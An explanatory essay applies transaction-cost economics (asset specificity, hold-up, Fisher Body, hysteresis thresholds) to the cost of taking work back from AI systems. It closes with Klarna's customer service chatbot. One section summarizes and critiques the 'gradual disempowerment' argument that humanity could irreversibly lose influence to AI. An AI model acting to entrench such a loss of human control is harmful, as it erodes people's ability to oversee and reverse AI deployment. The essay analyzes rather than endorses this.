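# Asset specificity and co-specialized infrastructure built around AI systems

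## What makes an asset specific, and specific to what

Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves from its current use or partner to the next best one. A mould cut for one car maker's door panel is highly specific because no other car maker has that door, whereas a delivery van is not, because a baker who stops delivering can sell it to a florist. From the 1970s, the economist Oliver Williamson used the idea to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and this work earned him a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

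Asset specificity also helps explain why work handed to AI can be hard to take back. An organization that adopts an AI system often changes other things to suit it, such as a building's floor plan, a vehicle's controls, data formats, contracts, and the routines of the remaining staff. Some of these are general-purpose assets, which keep most of their value in another use, including operation by people. Others are worth little unless a machine does the work. To return the work to human operation, which is called reversion, the organization has to convert or replace those assets, and usually has to end contracts and hire and retrain people as well. The reversal cost is the one-off total of these expenses. When it is high, an organization may keep using an AI system that it would not adopt if it were starting afresh.

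### Williamson's six kinds

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) treats specificity as the result of a choice. A firm that enters a long relationship with a supplier or customer can invest in special-purpose or general-purpose equipment. Special-purpose equipment is often cheaper to run but riskier, because it loses productive value if the relationship ends early. Two parties with general-purpose equipment can end the relationship if they disagree. Accepting specificity is therefore reasonable when the lower costs justify the risk.

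Williamson's list of the kinds of asset specificity grew from three to six. Englander, in *Technology and Oliver Williamson's economics*, finds three in the articles of 1979 and 1981: site, physical and human. Williamson added dedicated assets in a 1983 article, repeated the four kinds in his 1985 book, and had added brand-name capital and temporal specificity by 1991. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) names all six and adds that each brings its own hazards.

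Site specificity arises when two stages of production sit side by side to save on transport or stocks and both are expensive to move. An example is a data center next to the power plant that feeds it. Physical specificity comes from an asset's design, as with a sorting line whose bins only a robot arm can reach. Human specificity is skill that people acquire by working with one partner and cannot fully use elsewhere, such as what a claims clerk learns over a year about where one language model tends to go wrong.

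Dedicated assets are ordinary assets bought in a quantity that only one customer's demand justifies. A maker of server racks that doubles its factory to fill one AI company's order will have too many machines if the order lapses. Brand-name capital is reputation tied to one product or way of working, such as that of a translation agency that has renamed itself and advertised for years as fully automatic. Temporal specificity arises when a service is valuable only at a certain moment. A fraud-screening model has to return a result while the card payment is pending, and a replacement that arrives the next day is no use for the payments already made.

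A company's accounts don't reliably show how specific its assets are. Accountants separate fixed costs from variable ones, but Williamson pointed out that either kind can be specific or redeployable. Centrally located office buildings, trucks and aircraft are fixed costs, yet they are easy to put to other uses. Wages paid while employees learn one firm's peculiar procedures are variable costs, but the firm loses much of the value of that spending if the employees leave. An organization that judges its commitment to an AI system only by its capital budget will miss what it spent teaching people to work around the system.

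Williamson held that the costs of contracting, not technology, explain the shape of firms. Englander objected that the theory still relies on technology, because site and physical specificity are facts about technology. This objection has some force against the theory of the firm, but it matters less here because technology is partly a matter of choice. Williamson said in a footnote to his Nobel lecture that specificity is a design variable, and that a firm can redesign a product to have less of it if it accepts somewhat worse performance. The sorting line, for example, could have bins that people can also reach, though it would probably hold less.

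### Quasi-rent, hold-up and the loss of alternatives

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the exposure with figures for a hypothetical printing press. Its owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the life of the machine, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. A second publisher, who could use the press where it stands, would pay at most $3,500 a day.

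The quasi-rent of an asset already in place is what it earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. The press brings in $5,500 a day, costs $1,500 to run, and could earn $1,000 elsewhere, so its quasi-rent is $3,000 a day. This quasi-rent exists only because the money has already gone into a machine that is expensive to move. It is not profit, since the owner makes none, or a monopoly gain, since anyone may have been free to buy a press and compete for the contract.

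Suppose the first publisher claims to be short of money and offers $3,600. The owner will reluctantly accept, because the second publisher would pay less, and $3,600 still covers the running costs and leaves more than the press could earn anywhere else. The publisher has captured $1,900 of the quasi-rent and could have taken almost $2,000, the gap between the agreed price and the rival offer. With no second publisher in the area, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. This is called hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence on a specific asset to extract better terms after the investment has been made. A press owner can also hold up a newspaper that cannot find another press by tonight, by reporting sudden breakdowns and asking for more money. This can work even if the contract forbids it, because a court will not rule before the paper is due out.

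Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks and be printed on any press in the country. They also noted that a publisher who fears hold-up may pay for standby printing facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. Such a standby is a fallback, a way of doing the work without the usual system that is kept available, and it is valuable partly because it makes bargaining unnecessary.

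Their preferred remedy was common ownership. If the publisher buys the press, there are no longer two parties who could hold each other up. But ownership does not prevent the loss of value, which matters more to an organization thinking of taking work back from machines. Before buying, a publisher would choose any other method of printing that cost less than $5,500 a day. Once the press is installed, $3,000 of the daily $4,000 is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. The press now costs the publisher only $2,500 a day to keep, the $1,500 of running costs plus the $1,000 forgone by not moving it. Even if nobody behaves badly, another method must now cost less than $2,500 a day to be worth switching to, which is less than half the earlier threshold.

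Williamson called the change from a market with many sellers to a dealing between two parties the "fundamental transformation". Many qualified suppliers may bid for a contract at the outset. If the work needs no special investment, the winner must keep matching rival bids to retain it. But if the winner and the customer sink money into assets tailored to each other, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms at renewal. Specificity also comes from the staff on both sides, who learn the work by doing it, develop a shorthand, and come to trust particular people. In the Nobel lecture, Williamson stressed that some specificity is visible from the start while some builds up during the contract, so a firm can become dependent without having chosen to.

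The same thing can happen between machines and people. When an organization first considers an AI system, its existing staff are in effect one of the bidders. A few years after the handover, they have left or forgotten the work, the premises have changed, and the human bid is much higher. Running costs and the assets both affect how high that bid can go before returning to human staff stops making sense, and both help explain why organizations adopt and abandon AI systems at different prices.

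### The quarrel over Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up comes from the American car industry, though its facts are in dispute. According to Klein and colleagues, carmakers around 1919 were switching from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required expensive stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, a coachbuilder, and promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from the firm to persuade it to invest in the machines. This promise protected Fisher against hold-up but exposed General Motors to it, so the contract also set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, capped it based on what other customers paid, and provided for arbitration.

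Demand then jumped, and by 1924 more than 65 percent of the cars General Motors built had closed bodies. Output per machine also rose sharply, but the price formula did not include the cost of capital, and General Motors came to think it was paying far too much. In this account, Fisher also refused to put its body plants next to the General Motors assembly plants, which would have been more efficient but would have tied Fisher still more closely to its customer. General Motors opened talks to buy the rest of Fisher in 1924 and completed the merger in 1926.

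Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described this line of work as an extension of Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist. But in an article published in 2000, Coase disputed that any hold-up had taken place. His opponents had mentioned only in a footnote that General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher Body in 1919, at the time of the contract. This weakens their case, because a majority owner is an unlikely victim of hold-up. The 1978 article answers that later events show the Fisher brothers kept complete control despite the sale. But those events are what is in dispute, so this answer comes close to assuming its conclusion.

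Judged on the share purchase alone, the Fisher Body case is poor proof that specific assets lead to extortion, but it is still a fair illustration of a specific asset. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) makes the more modest point that car bodies do not trade on an open market, so Fisher could not have switched its new capacity to other car makers immediately and without cost. That is true whether or not the Fisher brothers ever took advantage of anyone. The contract also included a clause that was written to protect one side's investment but left the other side dependent. A customer makes the same type of promise when it commits to a minimum spend over several years so that an AI supplier will build capacity.

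The wider theory has support beyond this one case. Williamson reported in 2009 that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and that the results broadly supported it. Most of that support is for the prediction that firms tend to bring work in-house where assets are specific. Many of the studies correlate ownership with proxies for contracting difficulty, and very few observe the disputes themselves. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that high specificity can sometimes favor keeping two firms separate instead, once their outside options matter and their investments have several dimensions. Whichever view of ownership is right, going back can be costly because some assets are worth much less in any other use, which no one in these debates denies.

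### Who profits, and what it costs to return

In 1986 David Teece, another economist of the firm, reached a similar idea by asking why inventors so often fail to make money from their inventions. His answer was complementary assets, meaning anything besides the technology that is needed to get value from it, such as plant, data, staff or distribution. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) retell the standard example in *Going Headless?*, in which EMI invented the CT scanner but General Electric and Siemens made the profits because they had the factories, hospital sales forces and service networks.

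Teece sorted these assets by dependence. A generic asset needs no adjustment to the innovation, and anyone can rent it. A specialized asset depends on the innovation, but the innovation could work with a substitute. Co-specialized assets depend on each other, so each loses value without the other. Hydari and Muzaffar apply the scheme to companies that sell AI products for law, accounting or medicine. They class computing power as generic and proprietary data about the field as specialized. The co-specialized assets are the ones that let a client rely on the output: the signature of a licensed professional, regulated procedures, the trail of evidence behind a conclusion, and the official records someone must check it against.

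Teece asked who captures the profit, and mutual dependence is decisive there because it determines who can bargain with whom. The cost of reversion depends only on whether the asset relies on the AI system, since whether the system also relies on the asset makes no difference to someone about to switch the system off. A specialized asset can therefore be as much of an obstacle to reversion as a co-specialized one.

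Some assets that are co-specialized in Teece's sense affect how profit is divided but also make it easier to go back to working without an AI system. An accountant who signs off AI-drafted audits may be indispensable to the firm selling the AI product, and the product may multiply the number of audits the accountant can handle. Without the product, the accountant can still audit with the same license and evidence files, though more slowly.

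### One model, one supplier, or any machine

Williamson and Teece both leave open what an asset is specific to. With AI, there are at least three possibilities: one model, one supplier, or machine operation in general.

Instructions and test sets tuned to one model's behavior are specific to that model, and may need rewriting when the same supplier releases the next version. Software written for one company's private interface is specific to that supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar mention the plugins that outside firms such as Wolfram built for ChatGPT in 2023, which OpenAI later discontinued unilaterally. Such losses make supplier switching (replacing one AI system with another) expensive. They do not in themselves prevent people from taking over the work, because a person does not need the old prompts.

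The third possibility, specificity to machine operation, is the only one that directly blocks reversion to human labor, because the work requires the asset whether a person or a machine does it. A driver needs a seat and controls, and a warehouse picker needs an aisle to walk down. If the vehicle or building lacks them, people can't operate it, even though any AI supplier may be able to.

A remedy for one kind of dependence may not reduce another. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to software tools and data, makes it easier to replace one agent with another. But Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, doubt that this frees anyone completely, because the company whose agent receives the user's request still decides which tools the agent tries first. Borrowing the terms of the 1978 analysis, they say that a firm that tailors its product to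 one agent's way of ranking and routing tools creates a quasi-rent that the agent's owner can take.

An open standard doesn't help a customer return to human work if nobody can operate the software by hand. Some founders and investors now advise specialist AI companies to go "headless", which means giving up their own screens and workflows and offering their expertise only as a service that other companies' agents call. A customer of such a company could easily change agents, but the customer's staff couldn't use the software themselves if the old screens were gone.

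Much of what becomes specific to machines is harder to see than a missing screen. The second paper by Hydari and Muzaffar uses the term "rule debt" for what accumulates when an organization's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into instructions for agents. The rules for when to escalate an insurance claim or how to rank a supplier may end up in a prompt that has no owner, version history or record of tests. Their concern is governance, but staff who took the work back would also have to find those rules and reconcile them with official policy before applying them. This adds to the reversal cost even where every desk and telephone is still in place.

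The three kinds of dependence also interact. Human operation can serve the same purpose as the second publisher in the printing example, because as long as people could do the work at a tolerable cost, that cost limits what an AI supplier can charge. An organization that makes its premises unusable by people loses this limit and must rely on competition between suppliers, which is weak if its software fits only one of them. Supplier contracts can also make returning to human operation more expensive, though not physically impossible, because a fee for early termination is due whether the work goes to a rival system or to human staff.

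### Measuring the loss

Specificity is simple to measure in principle. *Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note on high-tech industries, defines its degree by how much value an asset loses when it shifts to its next best use. The note's example is the plug of an iPhone charger, which doesn't work with an Android phone. The printing press earns $4,000 a day after running costs where it is now. It would earn $1,000 if moved elsewhere, a loss of 75 percent, or $2,000 if rented on the spot to the second publisher, a loss of 50 percent. The press is identical in both cases, so specificity depends on who else is around to use an asset, and can change even if the asset stays the same.

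Real figures are harder to get, so researchers have often used questionnaires that ask managers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far their equipment or training suits one partner. *The many faces of asset specificity*, a review of this literature, found the measures inconsistent and rather ad hoc. These ratings can rank firms within one survey but do not measure losses in money.

One way to measure an asset's specificity is to compare its auction price with the cost of replacing it. The economists Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro did this using confidential sales records from three large aerospace plants that had closed in southern California. On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Even machine tools, which normally have a good second-hand market, sold for less than 40 cents. The industry was shrinking, so some of the natural buyers were presumably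 short of work themselves, and part of the discount probably reflects bad timing. Still, a loss of nearly three quarters is large for equipment that was mostly not unique to one customer.

Amir Kermani and Yueran Ma later covered many more industries by collecting the liquidation estimates that American companies file in bankruptcy. They found that in the average industry, property, plant and equipment would sell for about 35 percent of its net book value, and for less if it was hard to move or built to order. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, which is a percentage of replacement cost rather than of depreciated book value. Both suggest that industrial assets normally sell at a heavy loss, even when they are not designed around AI.

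An asset's resale price is what an outsider would pay for it, but an organization that wants its work back can instead keep the asset for its own people to use, and the two values can be far apart. Specialized AI chips may sell well but be of no use to a claims department that has gone back to clerks, though the proceeds can help pay for the clerks' desks. A call center in a remote town may be nearly impossible to sell and still serve returning staff well. Because the owner can choose the better option, the resale price is the least it can recover, and the 72 cents lost on the average dollar of aerospace equipment is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. How much more an organization recovers depends on whether people can still work with what it has built.

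## How specific assets change the decision to hand work to AI and take it back

An organization can avoid building things that only machines can use by keeping its premises, forms and timetable as they are and giving a clerk's work to an AI system. If the system performs poorly, the clerk can take the work back. But much of the gain from a new technology comes only after a wider rebuild, because the old arrangement suits the old way of working.

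### Why organizations rebuild around a technology

The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. By 1899, power stations had been selling electricity for nearly two decades, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced only the engine at first, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use a single-storey factory with a lighter roof, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Making these changes usually required a new building, and owners whose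 old plants still made money were slow to scrap them.

An owner who had put up a new building for electric power could not cheaply go back to steam, since the building had no shafts and its roof might not have been strong enough to carry them. Hardly anyone minded, because electricity remained the better choice.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply similar reasoning to AI. Suppose a restaurant has always ordered the same quantity of avocados each week. If it used AI to forecast demand, its orders would vary widely from week to week, which would cause problems for a supplier who plans around steady orders. The supplier could hold more stock to absorb the swings, or start forecasting too and coordinate with the restaurant. In a 2024 article on system-wide change, the three economists analyzed this kind of choice formally. Modular organization, in which one task can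 change without disturbing the others, makes AI easier to adopt but gives up the benefits of fitting tasks closely together. An organization that can coordinate its decisions may gain more from AI by redesigning the whole system.

Modularity should also make it cheaper to take work back from AI, because a person can resume one task while everything around it stays the same. The close fit that makes a redesign profitable therefore often makes it expensive to undo, and an organization has to weigh the yearly gain against the cost of a reversal that may never happen.

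### A rule for lasting changes in cost

Let h be the yearly cost of doing the work with people and a the yearly cost of doing it with AI, both including wages, fees, supervision and mistakes. Handing the work over has a one-off conversion cost, K. Taking it back has a reversal cost, S, less whatever the organization gets for selling equipment it no longer needs. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the organization could earn on its money elsewhere. At 10 percent, spending $10m once is equivalent to spending $1m every year forever.

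If the costs are going to stay where they are, adopting AI saves h − a every year, which is worth (h − a)/r today. Adoption pays if this exceeds K. Once AI is in place, going back saves a − h every year and pays if (a − h)/r exceeds S. Rearranging gives two thresholds:

- Adopt AI if a is below h − rK.
- Return to people if a is above h + rS.

The range between the thresholds is the hysteresis band, where an organization keeps doing what it already does. The band's width is r(K + S). The second threshold does not include K because K is a sunk cost by then.

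Suppose an operation costs $12m a year when people do the work. Converting it to AI costs $10m, and reversing the conversion costs $15m: $10m for premises and equipment and $5m for hiring and retraining. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the organization adopts AI if it costs less than $11m a year and reverts only if it costs more than $13.5m. If it adopts AI at $10.5m a year and the cost then rises to $13m, it stays with AI, although people would be $1m a year cheaper. An organization with the same costs that had never adopted AI would not adopt it at that price.

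The timing of the decision also matters, because AI equipment wears out and an organization can put the money for renewing it toward leaving instead. If renewal costs $8m, going back costs only $7m more than staying, and the reversion threshold drops from $13.5m to $12.7m, ignoring later renewals. An organization that is unhappy with its AI system may therefore do best to wait until the equipment wears out.

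### Paying for a way back

Suppose a different design costs $2m more to install but leaves the premises usable by people, so S is $5m instead of $15m. The reversion threshold falls to $12.5m. The adoption threshold also falls, from $11m to $10.8m, because conversion now costs $12m.

If the cost of AI rises permanently above $13.5m, the organization will revert under either design, and the flexible one will save it $10m. A 20 percent chance of saving $10m is worth $2m, so the flexible design is worth the extra $2m if the chance of such a rise, discounted for the wait, exceeds 20 percent. A saving five years away is worth 62 percent as much as one today, so a rise expected in five years would need a probability of about 32 percent to justify the extra spending.

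The true break-even point is at most 20 percent, because the flexible design also helps after smaller rises. If the cost settles at $13m, an organization with the rigid design stays and overpays by $1m a year forever, a loss worth $10m. With the flexible design, it pays $5m to leave.

The flexible design can be worth its cost even if the customer never takes the work back from the AI, because the reversion threshold limits what an AI supplier without rivals can charge. The design lowers that limit by $1m a year, as long as the supplier knows that the customer could leave.

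### What uncertainty adds

These thresholds assume that a change in cost is permanent. Avinash Dixit's 1989 article *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* drops that assumption and models firms that enter and leave a market while the price of their product moves at random. A firm that pays to enter may regret it if the price falls next month, and a firm that pays to leave may regret it if the price recovers. Waiting has value because it keeps the choice open. Dixit found that firms should therefore enter and leave later than the simple rule implies, and that the effect is large even when the one-off costs are small.

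The same method works for the operation above. Let the yearly cost of AI drift at random with no trend, and let σ be the size of a typical change over a year. The middle of the hysteresis band stays at $12.25m. Half its width, w, is the solution to

w − tanh(βw)/β = r(K + S)/2, where β = √(2r)/σ.

The right-hand side is half the width of the band under certainty, and the tanh (hyperbolic tangent) term is the amount uncertainty adds. If σ is $1m, w is about $3.3m, compared with $1.25m under certainty.

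| Thresholds in $m a year | Adopt below, costs permanent | Revert above, costs permanent | Adopt below, costs uncertain | Revert above, costs uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid design (K = 10, S = 15) | 11.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| Flexible design (K = 12, S = 5) | 10.8 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 14.4 |

Under uncertainty, the organization should keep using an AI system that costs $3m a year more than people, because the cost may fall again. Uncertainty also makes the flexible design more attractive. Although it costs $2m more to install, the organization should adopt it at almost the same price as the rigid design, because it is less risky to adopt a system that is easy to abandon.

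Small one-off costs still matter under uncertainty. Cutting K and S to a tenth of their values would shrink the rigid design's band from $2.5m to $0.25m if costs were permanent, but only from $6.5m to about $2.6m if they were uncertain. A random drift is a simplification, because AI costs can jump when a supplier withdraws a model, and the price of a given capability has tended to fall. That falling price gives an organization that regrets its choice another reason to wait.

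### What formal models assume about switching

Several 2026 models of the decision to delegate work to AI differ widely in how they treat the cost of switching. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) leaves it out. In its model, an organization gives each task to the person or AI agent with the lowest C + λR, where C is the direct cost, R measures what could go wrong, and λ is the weight the organization puts on risk. For AI, R combines unreliable output, regulatory breaches and reputational damage, so the organization may choose a person even when AI has a lower direct cost. Moving a task costs nothing in either direction, so K and S are both zero and the hysteresis band shrinks to the point where C + λR is the same for the person and the AI.

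Banerjee and colleagues call one of their results "Irreversibility of Automation". Once an AI agent is strictly cheaper than a given person, the organization never gives the task back to that person, provided that human costs stay fixed, AI costs never rise and switching costs are negligible. The result follows almost immediately from these conditions, since they rule out any reason to go back. Banerjee and colleagues state that it holds only under these conditions, and they list some changes that could bring about reversion, such as higher AI risk, new regulation or non-negligible switching costs. Switching costs do not belong on that list, because the cost of reversal can delay or prevent a return but cannot give an organization a reason to make one.

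Trouble with an AI system is often temporary, and returning to people until it passes means paying once to leave the system and again to come back. In the example, this could cost K + S, or $25m. If AI cost $8m a year more than people during the trouble, the trouble would have to last over three years to justify switching. A good fallback makes switching much cheaper, so going back and forth can make sense.

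*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models that situation. A supervisor moves one project between an autonomous AI agent and a person who works with AI help. An early mistake tends to mislead the agent later, so mistakes come in clusters. The supervisor therefore has reason to give the project to the person after a recent cluster and return it to the agent after a period with few mistakes. Switching in either direction incurs the same fixed fee. The researchers trained a switching policy on simulated projects using reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, then repeated the training with other fees.

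At the ordinary fee, a person was in charge 46 percent of the time if the project began with the AI, and 58 percent if an identical project began with the person. Doubling the fee changed these figures to 43 and 82 percent, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 39. Nearly all of the change came from projects that stayed with people, though, and each figure comes from a single training run, so its exact size may be partly due to chance.

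The fixed fee also means that taking over is as easy after a long period of autonomy as after a short one. It assumes that a capable person with working tools is always available. That may be realistic for a coding project that lasts a few hours, but it hardly applies to a building that people can no longer work in.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the rule above because it gives automation and rebuilding separate one-off costs. In its model, firms that already use AI sell services in a shared local market. A firm that keeps a team of specialists alongside the AI earns a wider margin on each sale, but it has to pay the team even when business is slow. If it lets the AI replace part of the team, it pays by use. To rebuild the team later, it has to recruit and train people and restore its routines. If market conditions never changed, a firm would rebuild when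 the yearly gain exceeded r times the cost of rebuilding, which is the same rule in different notation.

Specialists spend much of their pay locally, so when firms drop their teams, they reduce each other's sales, which makes teams harder to afford. Under some conditions there are two stable outcomes, one in which every firm has a team and one in which none does. Every firm earns more in the first, but when no firm has a team, none gains by rebuilding its team alone.

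Firms' expectations can then decide which way the market goes. Suppose switching is free, keeping a team breaks even when half the firms have one, and each firm gets a chance to reorganize about once in ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a market in which 25 to 75 percent of firms have teams could move toward every firm having one or toward none, depending on what firms expect the others to do. This trap can arise without specific assets. Banerjee and Wang propose payments from automated firms to firms with teams, which would sum to zero and end once every firm had rebuilt its team. Their results are mathematical, and it is not known whether any real town has local spending links strong enough to produce the trap.

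*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) also identifies other people's behavior as the obstacle to taking work back. Its model adapts an equation by the economist Brian Arthur, who explained how an inferior technology can win because each new user makes it more useful to the rest. The benefit of delegating to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Hila adds the assumption that quality falls as delegation spreads, because errors multiply and people lose the ability to catch them. The bonus can keep everyone delegating even as the results get worse.

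Hila writes of "onerous switching costs" and gives the example of someone who wants to leave an integrated cloud platform but stays because colleagues use it and everything works together. In the equation, though, leaving means losing the bonus every year, and there is no term for a one-off cost. In the reversion rule, that loss would raise h, the yearly cost of working with people. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing $2m a year is as bad as a reversal cost of $20m.

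### When the obstacle is lost skill

In two other models, taking work back is hard because of changes in the people themselves. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates some tasks to AI and does the rest alone. Practice raises the person's skill, and delegation lets it decay. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. But if the person delegates more whenever the AI does better and less whenever it does worse, they can end up either with full skill and no delegation, or with full delegation and only an untrained person's skill.

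A small difference in how much someone delegates at the start can determine whether they end up fully skilled or lose the skill. With the paper's default settings, someone exactly as good as the AI ends up fully skilled if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and loses the skill if they begin by delegating more. A better AI system lowers that limit. It also prolongs the period in which delegation seems to work, since results can improve at first and only later fall below what the person would have achieved without AI.

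Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, build a similar model and draw a stronger conclusion, that dependence on AI becomes practically irreversible. They assume that people learn faster when they already know something, so a person with no skill left learns very slowly. In their model, practice raises skill at the rate α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D), where H is skill on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the share of delegated work, and α is the speed of learning. From this they estimate that recovery from zero takes about 100/α, far longer than an institution can plan for.

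Their equation implies a shorter recovery than this if people stop delegating altogether. With D at zero, skill climbs from nothing to one half in about 4.6/α, because each gain speeds up the next. Recovery is slower than ordinary learning, but the loss isn't permanent. The trap lasts only while people keep delegating because the AI is better than they are, so an organization that could order its staff to practise would get out. In Park and colleagues' simulations, reserving 20 percent of tasks for unaided work preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline. For each of four fields, they fitted the rate of forgetting to a single observation, which they acknowledge leaves no data to test the fit.

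Neither model includes physical assets. In both, a person can do the next task unaided at no cost, though perhaps badly. But even a perfectly trained picker could not work in a warehouse with no aisles. The models also leave out hiring. A firm whose staff have forgotten the work can recruit people who learned it elsewhere, as long as someone still trains such workers.

Specialized assets also make reversal difficult sooner than lost skills do. The aisles are missing from the first day, whereas trained staff are lost over years. The cost of reversal therefore comes mostly from equipment and contracts at first, and the share due to lost staff grows over time.

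Lost skill can also undo the benefit of a flexible design. If returning staff were permanently less productive, the work might cost $13.2m a year with people instead of $12m. Even with the flexible design's reversal cost of $5m, the organization would then return the work to people only if the AI cost more than $13.7m a year, which is higher than the original threshold for the rigid design.

### Staying by preference and staying by cost

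An organization that still uses AI after ten years may be better off with it. This is the only kind of persistence in the result by Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, and it is also why no factory went back to steam power. An outside observer would see the same thing if the organization instead wanted its old staff and premises back but found the price too high.

The two cases can be told apart by asking what the organization would do if reversal were free. In the example with permanent costs, an organization paying less than $12m a year for AI would still keep using it. One paying between $12m and $13.5m would take the work back at once, so only the cost of reversal keeps it using AI. Lowering that cost, through better design or a subsidy, could change the second organization's decision but not the first's.

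Reversal cost can keep an organization using AI only if the loss from staying is limited. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a reversal cost of $15m prevents a return to people while AI costs up to $1.5m a year more than they do, or about $3.5m more under the uncertainty in the table. If AI permanently cost $24m a year, twice as much as people, the reversal cost would have to exceed $120m to prevent a return. Specific assets can explain why an organization keeps a disappointing system, but there is usually another reason if it keeps a ruinous one, such as a lack of cash to pay for the change or a shortage of people who can do the work.

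The rule compares only the organization's own costs, but some harms from AI fall on others. Suppose a system costs its owner $10m a year and does $5m of damage to the public. The total of $15m is above the reversion threshold, so the work should go back to people if everyone's costs are counted. The owner counts only its own $10m, so it would not want to revert even if reverting cost less.

### What the gradual disempowerment argument requires

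This difference between private and public costs is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover by AI. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems need people less and are under less pressure to look after them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

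The damage can spread because companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

The argument for the early stages assumes only that organizations prefer AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. Low prices and competition are enough to cause this, even if nobody is trapped and no asset is specific to machines.

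However, a preference for AI doesn't explain why a loss would be irreversible. If AI remained better by everyone's standards, there would be nothing to reverse, and if it became worse for the firms that use it, they would start to abandon it. A loss is irreversible only if people want to go back and can't. The paper explains this partly by a loss of skills, because firms and workers stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace, even before it can. An economy that caters mostly to AI might also stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on. The paper's main explanation is power, since people may no longer have the money or political influence to insist on changing course by the time they want to.

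Specific assets strengthen this argument but do not prove it. A government that still answered to its citizens could order reversion and spread the cost over many years by replacing equipment as it wore out. The total cost would probably exceed the sum of what each firm would pay to revert on its own, because thousands of firms would need the same builders and trainers at once. That expense gives opponents of reversion a strong case, but it does not make reversion impossible. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further and posits a level of institutional ability below which recovery is no longer feasible, because rebuilding has to compete for funds with AI systems that already do the job. But the paper assumes this threshold and offers no evidence of where it lies.

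In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening, form movements and fight over new technology, and these reactions could slow the process, split it into different paths or reverse it. The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but they answer with another reinforcing loop, in which economic power weakens political resistance. They don't show that this loop must be stronger than the backlash.

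Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social forces that shape the outcome, so reversal can be possible but still expensive. In terms of the reversion rule, a successful protest movement could win regulation that raises the cost of using AI, or persuade a government to pay part of the reversal cost. Its task would be much easier while the staff still remembered the work and the buildings still had room for them.

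## Customer service desks that brought people back

A customer service desk needs a chat or telephone system, a record of each customer's earlier dealings, and people who know the product. An AI system can take over many of the conversations while all of this stays in place. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both gave such work to AI, then announced that they would bring people back, and they seem to have done so quickly and at little cost. But neither company gave up its AI system, so their experience is weaker evidence of what a complete return would cost.

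### Klarna's chatbot and its freelancers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024 that runs on OpenAI's models. In a customer story titled *Klarna*, OpenAI reported that the chatbot held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. The estimated gain in profit for 2024 was $40 million.

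Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, says the company laid nobody off to achieve this. According to the trade publication CX Dive, he said that Klarna had stopped using some agents who worked for outside customer service companies, and that these agents "just shifted" to other work. The chatbot could replace them because many customers asked only simple things, such as whether they had paid. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation and soon passed him to a person. He called it a filter in front of customer support (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

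In May 2025 Klarna was still outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" whom Siemiatkowski mentioned to Bloomberg, as PYMNTS reported in *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If two-thirds of the chats were enough work for 700 agents and the other third were equally hard, 350 agents could have handled that third. Some of the few thousand may have worked part time or dealt with things other than chats, but the gap suggests that the chatbot had mostly handled the short questions.

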